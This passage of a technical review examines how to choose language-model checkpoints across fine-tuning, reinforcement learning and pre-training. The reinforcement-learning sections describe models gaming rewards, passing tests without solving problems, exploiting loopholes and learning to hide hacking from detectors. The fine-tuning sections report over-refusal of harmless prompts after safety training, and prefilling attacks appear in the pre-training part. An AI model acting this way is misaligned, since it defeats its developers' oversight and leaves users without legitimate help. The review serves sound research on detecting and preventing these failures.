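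Fine-tuning can also change how well a model's confidence ranks its answers by quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) used the prediction rejection ratio to measure this after each of ten fine-tuning epochs. A ratio of 1 means discarding the least confident answers removes the worst ones first, and 0 means it does no better than discarding answers at random. The ratio sometimes fell sharply from one epoch to the next, by 0.290 in the worst case.

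The best way to compute confidence also changed during training. Beam search generates text by keeping several candidate answers and scoring each one, and confidence can be computed from these scores in more than one way. In one example, confidence based on the ratio between candidates' scores worked well in the first epochs, but confidence based on the sum of the scores worked better later. A developer who plans to let a model abstain therefore has to choose the checkpoint and the confidence method together.

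Most other evidence compares a model only before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show at which epoch calibration got worse. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and example responses) made the calibration of several open models significantly worse. Label smoothing reduced the problem, though much less in some settings. It sets the target probability of the correct token slightly below 1, so training no longer rewards ever larger scores. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that smoothing improved calibration for every combination of model and dataset it tested, with little loss of accuracy.

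### Refusals during fine-tuning

Few studies measure refusals at successive checkpoints. One exception is *RefusalGuard* (2026), which followed LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests, through standard fine-tuning. The similarity between its internal pattern associated with refusing and the same pattern in the original model fell steadily from 0.91 to 0.63 as attacks on the model succeeded more often.

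A steady decline in refusals is harder to handle than a validation curve with a minimum, because there is no best point at which to stop training. The checkpoint with the strongest refusals has learned the least about the new task. The developer has to decide how much safety to give up for better performance, or change the training so that less safety is lost.

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on hostile prompts and selected a checkpoint from halfway through the available examples. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, depending on which hostile prompts it had trained on. But refusals rose from 20–22% to 74–84% for harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and from 4.5% to 32–36% for ordinary harmless prompts. Choosing the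 checkpoint with the fewest successful attacks could therefore select a model that refuses most harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

Comparing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts at each checkpoint helps to avoid this. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots the two separately across the checkpoints of its fine-tuning runs. The developer could then set a maximum rate for refusing harmless requests and choose the checkpoint that refuses the most harmful ones within that limit.

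Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" is the simplest method, but it can also distort the comparison. In an experiment that fine-tuned a small chat model on mathematics problems, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used a language model to identify refusals instead, because phrase matching misses refusals after fine-tuning has changed a model's style. With phrase matching, a later checkpoint could appear to refuse less often because it words its refusals differently.

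## Experiments on reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a mathematics problem can come from a program that checks the final answer. The reward for a summary or a piece of advice usually comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. Both are proxies for what the developer wants, so a run can keep raising the reward after the answers have started to get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, a well-known example of training on the wrong signals.

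### Why the reward can rise while quality falls

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because each checkpoint needs many new ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then trained a version of GPT-3 to maximize a proxy's score and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

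Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise. Training toward high proxy scores then partly selects for answers that the proxy overrates by chance. If both parts follow bell-shaped distributions, the expected gain in quality is:

true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, a gain of 2 on the proxy means a true gain of 1. Quality rises less than the reward, but it still rises whenever the reward does, so this kind of error can't explain the fall.

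Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy scores longer answers higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward answers far longer than any in those data, even though the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen models in other experiments produce very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

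### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the model's distance from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that gave the calibration error in the theory of loss. Here it compares the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the trained model's answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward closely follows:

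R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of training, and the second is the damage, which eventually outweighs it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where R is b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | Divergence d² | Gain in true reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
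| 4.48 | 20 | **1.79** |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The shape around the peak is the same for any positive a and b. At x times the best distance, the model has x(1 − log x) times the best gain. Without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and x is approximately the training time divided by the ideal training time. A run a third too long keeps 95% of the best gain, and one that stops a third too early keeps 94%. A run twice the ideal length keeps 61%, and at 2.7 times the ideal length there is no gain left. A developer therefore only needs a checkpoint reasonably near the peak.

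The developer sees only the proxy score, so it is hard to know where the gold score peaks. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which makes the peak later and higher. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 4.48 to 6.41 and raises it from 1.79 to 2.24. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model being trained mattered little, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence.

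Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, making it level off sooner without improving it at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Collecting new preference data during the run may work better. If the developer retrains the reward model k times at equal distances along the way, the formula becomes:

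R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

At d = 8, one reward model gives a gain of 1.35 and two in succession give 3.56. These gains are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, assuming that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances can be summed across rounds.

### Later work on the curve

Preference-tuning methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's comparisons of answers and found that the same formula fitted well. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

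Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model should move for a given amount of preference data. They prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the limit, so the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

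In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. But they optimized by choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers or by reweighting the answers, and they leave tests on trained models to future work. Their formula suggests that a developer with little preference data should choose an earlier checkpoint, but it doesn't give a step number.

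### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Theory gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to make models overconfident, because a model rewarded for correct answers earns the most on average when it puts all its probability on its best guess. The usual historical example is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compared the model before and after post-training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often damages calibration.

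Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. Ordinary training gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then asked the model to state its confidence in each answer, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

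The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
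| Ordinary reward | **63.0%** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward plus a separate confidence model | **63.0%** | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for calibrated confidence | 62.1% | **0.03** | **0.69** | **56.2%** | **0.21** | **0.68** |

Ordinary training reduced the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and increased it on the other tests. The improvement on HotpotQA came from better answers, not from better-calibrated confidence. The trained model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the values for a model that always reports 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence increased the calibration error.

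Training on mathematics problems gave the same pattern. The ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects. A developer who checks calibration only on the trained task could therefore conclude that reinforcement learning improved calibration overall.

Recalibration could bring the ECE on HotpotQA to zero by replacing every 100% with 63%, but the confidence still couldn't be used to rank the answers. The probabilities of the answer's tokens were more informative. They were also badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, so a developer could have used them to decide when the model should abstain. This worked less well on the other tests, where the AUROC was 0.60, and hardly at all for the model trained on mathematics.

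Damani and colleagues review other studies with similar results. Training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining from questions they couldn't answer, and longer reasoning could make them more overconfident.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In the HotpotQA experiment, the model before reinforcement learning was much less accurate on the trained task than the final model, and its confidence was nearly as uninformative. Deploying it instead would have reduced the ECE on other tests only from 0.46 to 0.40. Stopping training partway might have produced a better checkpoint than either, but the table covers only the start and end of the run.

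Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their model writes an answer, analyzes how uncertain it is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to:

p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of success, so q = p, and by choosing the answer with the highest p. Suppose it believes that one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. The first answer earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. The second earns at most 0.09.

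Not every proper loss would work here. If the logarithmic loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, even if the model honestly reported 30% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model could earn more on a hard question by giving up. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper loss avoids this problem if its weight in the reward isn't too large.

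The new reward reduced the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests, it halved the calibration error compared with ordinary training. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward, not the instructions.

A separate confidence model, fitted after ordinary training, came close on HotpotQA but requires running two large models. Neither method was well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. In the mathematics experiment, a short round of supervised fine-tuning before the new training gave the best calibration but reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, below the starting model's 47.8%.

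This is strong evidence that overconfidence isn't an unavoidable cost of longer reinforcement learning, although the experiments used only one base model.

### Selecting by the hardest training questions

A developer with a finished run still has to choose one of its checkpoints, and testing all of them can be expensive because each has to write long answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a rule that uses only numbers the training program already produces. For each checkpoint:

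1. Collect the questions from the last 100 training steps. With eight questions per step, this gives 800 questions, and the model has answered each one eight times.
2. Measure the model's uncertainty on each answer as the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of each token. Average this over the eight answers.
3. Rank the questions from most to least uncertain and keep the top few percent. At 3%, this leaves 24 questions.
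4. Average the rewards for all the answers to these questions. This average is the checkpoint's score.

The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues argue that easy questions make it hard to tell checkpoints apart, while success on hard ones shows which checkpoint has learned something that will carry over to new problems. Difficulty depends on the model's current uncertainty, so a question can count as hard early in the run but not later.

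The researchers trained three small models, each with at most about a billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints. They repeated each setup three times. The table averages the reported accuracies over the nine combinations of model and training set.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
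| Average training reward | 38.3% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| Reward on validation questions | 38.2% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6% | **6.7%** | 10.1% | 20.4% |
| Reward on the hardest training questions | **39.1%** | **6.7%** | **10.5%** | **23.1%** |

Nguyen and colleagues counted their rule as best in 20 of the 36 comparisons and the last checkpoint as best in seven, with near ties included in the count. On average across all 36, the rule beat the last checkpoint by about 1.2 points.

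Most of that advantage comes from two tests that are weaker evidence than the others. AMC 2023 has only about 50 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about two points. MATH-500 isn't fully independent, because the researchers used it to choose what percentage of questions to keep. On Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, the advantage averages only 0.2 points. The last checkpoint also scored higher than the one selected by validation reward on three of the four tests, and it was also competitive in the experiments on supervised fine-tuning.

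The rule takes little enough compute to be worth trying. However, it relies on the training reward, so a checkpoint that earns high rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring could rank first, which is an important limitation for safety. The experiments also measured only accuracy. Although the rule uses uncertainty to find hard questions, it doesn't test whether the selected checkpoint's confidence is calibrated.

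### Selecting by reward on new questions

Validation reward addresses a different problem, overfitting to the training questions. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to understand implied meanings, such as an indirect request, and fixed their selection procedure in detail:

1. Save a checkpoint after every update.
2. Generate a new set of questions with the same method that produced the training questions. Take 100 from each of six categories and remove any that appeared in training.
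3. Have every checkpoint answer each question once, always choosing the most likely token so that random sampling doesn't affect the result.
4. Ask a judge whether each answer matches the reference answer. The judge is the original model from before this training. An answer counts as correct if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds its probability of "no" by more than 0.8.
5. Select the checkpoint with the most correct answers, and choose the later one in a tie.

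The same judge with the same threshold provided the correctness part of the reward during training, so the selection score is that part of the reward measured on new questions. None of these questions come from the four tests that Park and colleagues used for their final results, so the selection can't tune the model to those tests.

With 600 questions and an accuracy near 80%, a checkpoint's score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A run can have dozens of checkpoints, so the highest score among them probably overstates that checkpoint's true accuracy somewhat.

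Testing on new questions also can't reveal the judge's mistakes. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 80 of the 100 answers checked. If the model learns to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts, its score will rise on the new questions too. Only a different measure of quality, such as human ratings, could detect this.

When two checkpoints have the same score, Park and colleagues prefer the later one because it has learned more from the training signal. That is reasonable if the signal is reliable, but if the reward is flawed, Gao's curve is a reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint, which has usually moved less from the starting model.

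### When reward hacking appears

Checking answers with a program removes the reward model's errors, but the program can have loopholes. For example, a coding model might make the tests pass without solving the problem. Getting a high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. It may be rare at first, but training can quickly make it common because it earns a high reward.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when models start hacking during training. It recorded 325 runs in which models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems in environments with known loopholes. It defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts used a loophole.

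The starting model's rate of hacking poorly predicted when hacking would take over. Some models that hacked more often at first took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate, while others rarely hacked at first, then discovered a loophole and used it more and more. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing. Hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, and presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse.

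Onset varied even between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset in five repeats, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. A step number that was safe in one run may therefore be too late in another.

Their alternative is a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities that the model's next attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws simulated attempts, updates the probabilities according to patterns learned from a few real runs, and repeats. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger one with an error of 11.3%. It can only simulate hacks that the researchers know how to detect, and only on problems from the same collection.

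Onset is also defined so late that a checkpoint saved just before it may hack in nearly half of its attempts. A developer looking for a safe checkpoint would have to set a much lower limit on the rate of hacking and check each candidate directly.

Developers may be able to detect reward hacking from how training changes a model's weights. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction in which training had changed the weights at checkpoints 20 and 80. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was around 0.8 in a run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. This comparison could help when developers don't know what kind of hack to look for, but a change in direction can have other causes, so it doesn't prove that a checkpoint is unsafe.

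### An earlier checkpoint or changed training

For calibration, changing the reward was clearly better than going back to the starting model. It kept nearly all of the accuracy gain, and its calibration error was far lower than that of either the starting model or the final model trained with the ordinary reward. For overoptimization of a reward model, penalizing divergence did no better than early stopping, but larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak, which choosing a different checkpoint cannot do.

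Changing the training also looks like a better remedy for reward hacking than deploying an early checkpoint, although the evidence is less direct. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to find a better order for the same training problems. Real runs using that order trained 96.6% longer before hacking took over, and the models became better at solving the problems without hacking. The comparison was between orders, so it doesn't show how well an early checkpoint from the worse run would have done.

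Another approach is to change the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the researchers used the prompt to tell two models about a loophole in the test. Both models exploited it nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never did so once the researchers removed that part of the prompt. The last checkpoint can therefore behave well without that part, even if the model cheated throughout training. However, the models presumably learned little about the intended task from rewards they earned by cheating, and they might cheat again if a user's prompt resembled the one from training.

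Developers can also remove the loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes adding examples of corrected behavior to mid-training, removing leaked solutions from the coding environments, searching for remaining exploits, and auditing the model throughout reinforcement learning. The search found many exploits that the team had not seen during training and that its existing cleanup had missed. A run that appears free of hacking may therefore still contain exploits that a later checkpoint will use.

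Adding a hacking detector to the reward is riskier. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to hide their hacking from the detector. After such training, the checkpoint with the fewest detected hacks could be the one that hides its hacking best.

If retraining is too expensive, an earlier checkpoint is a reasonable fallback. The developer should choose it with a test independent of the training reward, because that reward may be highest at the checkpoints with the most hacking.

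## Experiments on pre-training checkpoints

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both build on the weights from pre-training, so a weakness in the chosen pre-training checkpoint can carry over into the deployed model. Such a weakness is hard to spot in advance because a pre-trained model only continues text, and a developer can't yet test how well it would follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The developer could find out directly by post-training every candidate, but that takes a lot of compute. Comparing checkpoints by loss and standard benchmarks, or taking the last one, requires much less.

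### Sudden swings between neighboring checkpoints

Wen, Wu and colleagues found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) that loss and benchmarks can miss large differences between checkpoints. They tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus, two families of language models whose developers publish the checkpoints and the training data. Each of their six tests contains a superficial pattern that leads to a wrong answer.

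| Test | Prompt | Superficial answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Examples label good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive"; classify a good review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Every worked example has the answer 83; solve −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | The worked examples have the answers 1, 2 and 3; work out 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
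| Surprising truths | The examples are obviously true or false; judge whether a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more; give the price of the ball | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | About 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed person's life; answer further questions about that person | None fixed | Depends on the person |

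On an arithmetic version of the successive-answers test, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval was only about 2,400 training steps, or 0.4% of the run. The test has 494 questions, so chance variation in which questions were included would typically move the score by about two points.

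The training loss stayed smooth during these swings, as did accuracy on ten datasets without misleading patterns. Wen and colleagues call the swings mode-hopping and found them in both families. In one persona test, the Olmo model identified Adolf Hitler from the facts roughly 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him ranged from 20% to 95% between neighboring checkpoints.

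The effects of fine-tuning also varied between checkpoints. Earlier research had shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When Wen and colleagues repeated this training from different pre-training checkpoints, harmful answers became more likely for some and slightly less likely for others.

The swings remained when Wen and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers, so they don't come only from small changes that tip the model's first choice. One extra training step hardly changed the results, even with a large learning rate, so the swings must build up over many steps.

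Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and superficial ones compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which kind the model uses. In a small experiment, they continued pre-training from one checkpoint with data that had favored one or the other in the original run. The model settled on the favored method, whereas random data produced more swings. This supports their explanation, but they ran the experiment on only one of the tests.

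### Two checkpoints after further training

To see whether the tests could guide selection, Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3: one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on them, and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They then gave both the same further training.

After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, compared with 29.8% for the later one. In a separate experiment, both checkpoints were fine-tuned on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tested with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help, so that the model continues without refusing. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness, compared with 21% for the later one.

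The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also beat the final checkpoints of both pre-training and mid-training on science and prefilling attacks, but the extra training improved results on tasks similar to the post-training data.

Wen and colleagues chose the two checkpoints before post-training them, so selection optimism on GPQA or the attacks can't explain the result. But they chose one for being unusually good and the other for being unusually bad, so the gap between them is probably larger than the gain a developer would get from replacing a typical last checkpoint.

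The comparison also included only two checkpoints, so tests with no predictive value would still pick the better one half the time. Wen and colleagues added some checkpoints from nearby points in the run, and the one at 4.5 trillion tokens remained the best. GPQA is also small enough that, even on its full set of 448 questions, a gap of 6.5 points is only about twice the standard error. The gap in robustness is much larger, but it comes from the same two checkpoints.

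The tests also often disagree with each other. Across checkpoints, the correlation between results on two collections of film reviews with flipped labels was only 0.43, and the correlation between film reviews and topic classification was close to zero. Few checkpoints therefore do well on every test, and some runs may have none that do. These results are a good reason to post-train more than one candidate if the budget allows, but they don't show that a developer can rely on these tests to choose a checkpoint.

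### The falling learning rate

As in supervised fine-tuning, an intermediate checkpoint is usually at a disadvantage, regardless of how many tokens it has seen, because the developer saved it before the learning rate had fallen. A high rate speeds up improvement early in a run, but it also makes each update overshoot, so the weights keep bouncing around a good solution until the rate comes down.

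Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, cite earlier work to argue that comparing intermediate checkpoints is unfair because their learning-rate schedules are incomplete. They therefore trained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters, each on a complete schedule, and studied only the final checkpoints. To measure the effect of 80 billion tokens of pre-training, for example, they trained a model for exactly 80 billion tokens instead of taking a checkpoint from a longer run.

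Wen's result is consistent with this. Settling the weights generally improves average performance, while the tests in the table above measure something that may not show up in the average. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint did better than the final ones despite its incomplete schedule, so it might have done better still with a complete one. A developer can test this by resuming training from the earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. This takes much less compute than a new run, but the extra tokens could also bring back the superficial behavior.

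### Merging pre-training checkpoints

Weight averaging, which helped image classifiers trained on noisy labels, can partly replace the falling learning rate. Researchers who work on pre-training usually call it merging. Suppose training starts from checkpoint c₀ and makes three updates, u₁, u₂ and u₃, with a saved checkpoint after each. The average of the three saved checkpoints is:

c₀ + u₁ + (2/3)u₂ + (1/3)u₃

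Averaging checkpoints reduces the weight of later updates, much as lowering the learning rate would. The match is only approximate, because a lower learning rate would also have changed the later updates themselves. *WSM* (2025) shows how to convert different learning-rate schedules into weights for the average.

ByteDance tested merging checkpoints on models with up to 200 billion parameters in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). While the learning rate was constant, merging raised one model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 31.1 to 36.6, and a larger model's from 54.3 to 61.6. ByteDance also split a run after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches for another 250 billion, keeping the learning rate constant in one and lowering it in the other. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch were clearly better than the lowered-rate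 branch at first and about equal to it later.

A simplified picture explains why merging works and when it doesn't. Suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best weights, and consider only one weight:

| Distances of two checkpoints from the best value | Their excess losses | Distance after merging | Excess loss after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −2 | 9 and 4 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
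| +3 and +2 | 9 and 4 | +2.5 | 6.25 |

Merging two checkpoints mostly cancels their errors if they lie on opposite sides, but produces a model worse than the better checkpoint if they lie on the same side. Once the learning rate has fallen, the checkpoints are so close together that merging changes little.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes this pattern in a run of 25 trillion tokens. Merged checkpoints scored higher than single ones on 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was constant. The gap narrowed during the last 5 trillion tokens, when the rate was falling, and had almost disappeared by the end. In direct comparisons, merging was no better than lowering the rate, but it was useful for estimating during the run how good the finished model would be.

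The interval between the merged checkpoints matters too. ByteDance found that, early in training, merging widely spaced checkpoints gave a worse model than not merging, probably because the average included weights from before the model had learned much. Later in the run, merging more checkpoints helped, and the overall score was almost one point higher with 15 than with three.

These gains may not last through post-training. Starting supervised fine-tuning from a merged model improved the result only sometimes. Merging was more reliable for repairing a run. ByteDance used an extremely high learning rate to make a small model's training collapse, then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and successfully resumed training.

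Merging is also only a partial remedy for mode-hopping. Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints whose results had swung on the successive-answers test. This reduced the swings but didn't remove them, so a developer who merges checkpoints may still end up with a model from a bad stretch of training.

### Overtraining

Long pre-training may also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an older model with about one billion parameters. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on instructions it was about 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so an unsuitable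 rate is unlikely to explain the result.

They didn't see the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. At that point, OLMo-7B had been trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 for OLMo-1B at 2.3 trillion tokens, so the larger model may not have been trained for long enough. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 finished pre-training at only about 170 tokens per parameter.

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the public checkpoints also differed in their learning rates, so they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights harmed models more the longer they had been pre-trained, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate. Eventually, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further pre-training.

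Their theory shows how this can happen in a simple linear network. The network learns the strongest features of its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by about σ². But once the network uses the feature, noise in the weights can distort it, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of inputs and γ² is the variance of the noise. The feature is worth learning only if:

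σ > 2dγ²

With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5. A feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and raises it by 0.5 through noise, so it helps. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and raises it by 0.1, so the network would do better without it. More noise moves the best stopping point earlier, as does a higher fine-tuning learning rate.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can avoid some of the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for the new task, long pre-training eventually hurt performance on that task in two of six cases. In four of the six, the fine-tuned model also got worse at predicting ordinary web text.

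*EvoLM* tested overtraining with complete schedules and larger models. The table shows its one-billion-parameter models after the same mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics. The other problems covered code, logic, tables and common sense.

| Pre-training tokens | Mathematics, most common of 16 answers | Other problems, most common of 16 answers | Other problems, at least one of 16 correct | Other problems, single answer |
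|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 21.4% | 31.0% | **65.3%** | 27.5% |
| 160 billion | 22.5% | **31.6%** | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| 320 billion | **25.0%** | 29.9% | 62.6% | **28.3%** |

Longer pre-training kept improving performance on mathematics, while two of the three scores on other problems fell slightly. Qi and colleagues read this as support for Springer's finding, but the evidence is mixed because accuracy with a single answer didn't fall. Each row of the table is a separate, complete run, so the results don't show how an early checkpoint from a longer run would perform.

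### A criterion based on simplicity

Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose a way to predict how well a checkpoint will adapt before the developer knows the later task. A good starting point should have many other good settings of the weights nearby, because fine-tuning can then reach one of them without moving far. They measure this with a quantity called free energy, which is approximately:

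free energy ≈ mK + λ log m

Here m is the number of fine-tuning examples, K is the lowest loss on the new task among the nearby weights, and λ measures how complex the model is around the checkpoint. A lower free energy is better. Since the new task is unknown, the paper estimates a similar quantity from the pre-training data and proves that, under certain assumptions, it bounds the free energy on the new task.

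The criterion can prefer a checkpoint with a higher pre-training loss if it is simpler. This happens when:

m / log m < (difference in λ) / (M × difference in loss)

M measures how different the new data are from the pre-training data. Suppose the simpler checkpoint has a λ 50 lower and a pre-training loss 0.01 higher. If M is 2, the criterion selects it for up to about 25,000 fine-tuning examples. If M is 20, the limit falls to about 1,900, so the pre-training loss matters more when the new data differ more from the pre-training data.

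Munn and Wei tested the criterion on small image classifiers, which they pre-trained on 64 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on 20 others. Free energy had a correlation of −0.82 with accuracy after fine-tuning on the full dataset and −0.89 when there were only five examples per class. The best of the other measures they compared reached −0.77 and −0.44. The pre-training loss was often nearly the same for all models by the end of training, so it couldn't distinguish them.

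However, these correlations come from comparing models trained with different settings, so they don't show that the criterion can pick the best checkpoint within one run. The theory also assumes that each checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which is doubtful for a language model partway through pre-training. Munn and Wei add that free energy is still hard to compute for models with tens of billions of parameters.

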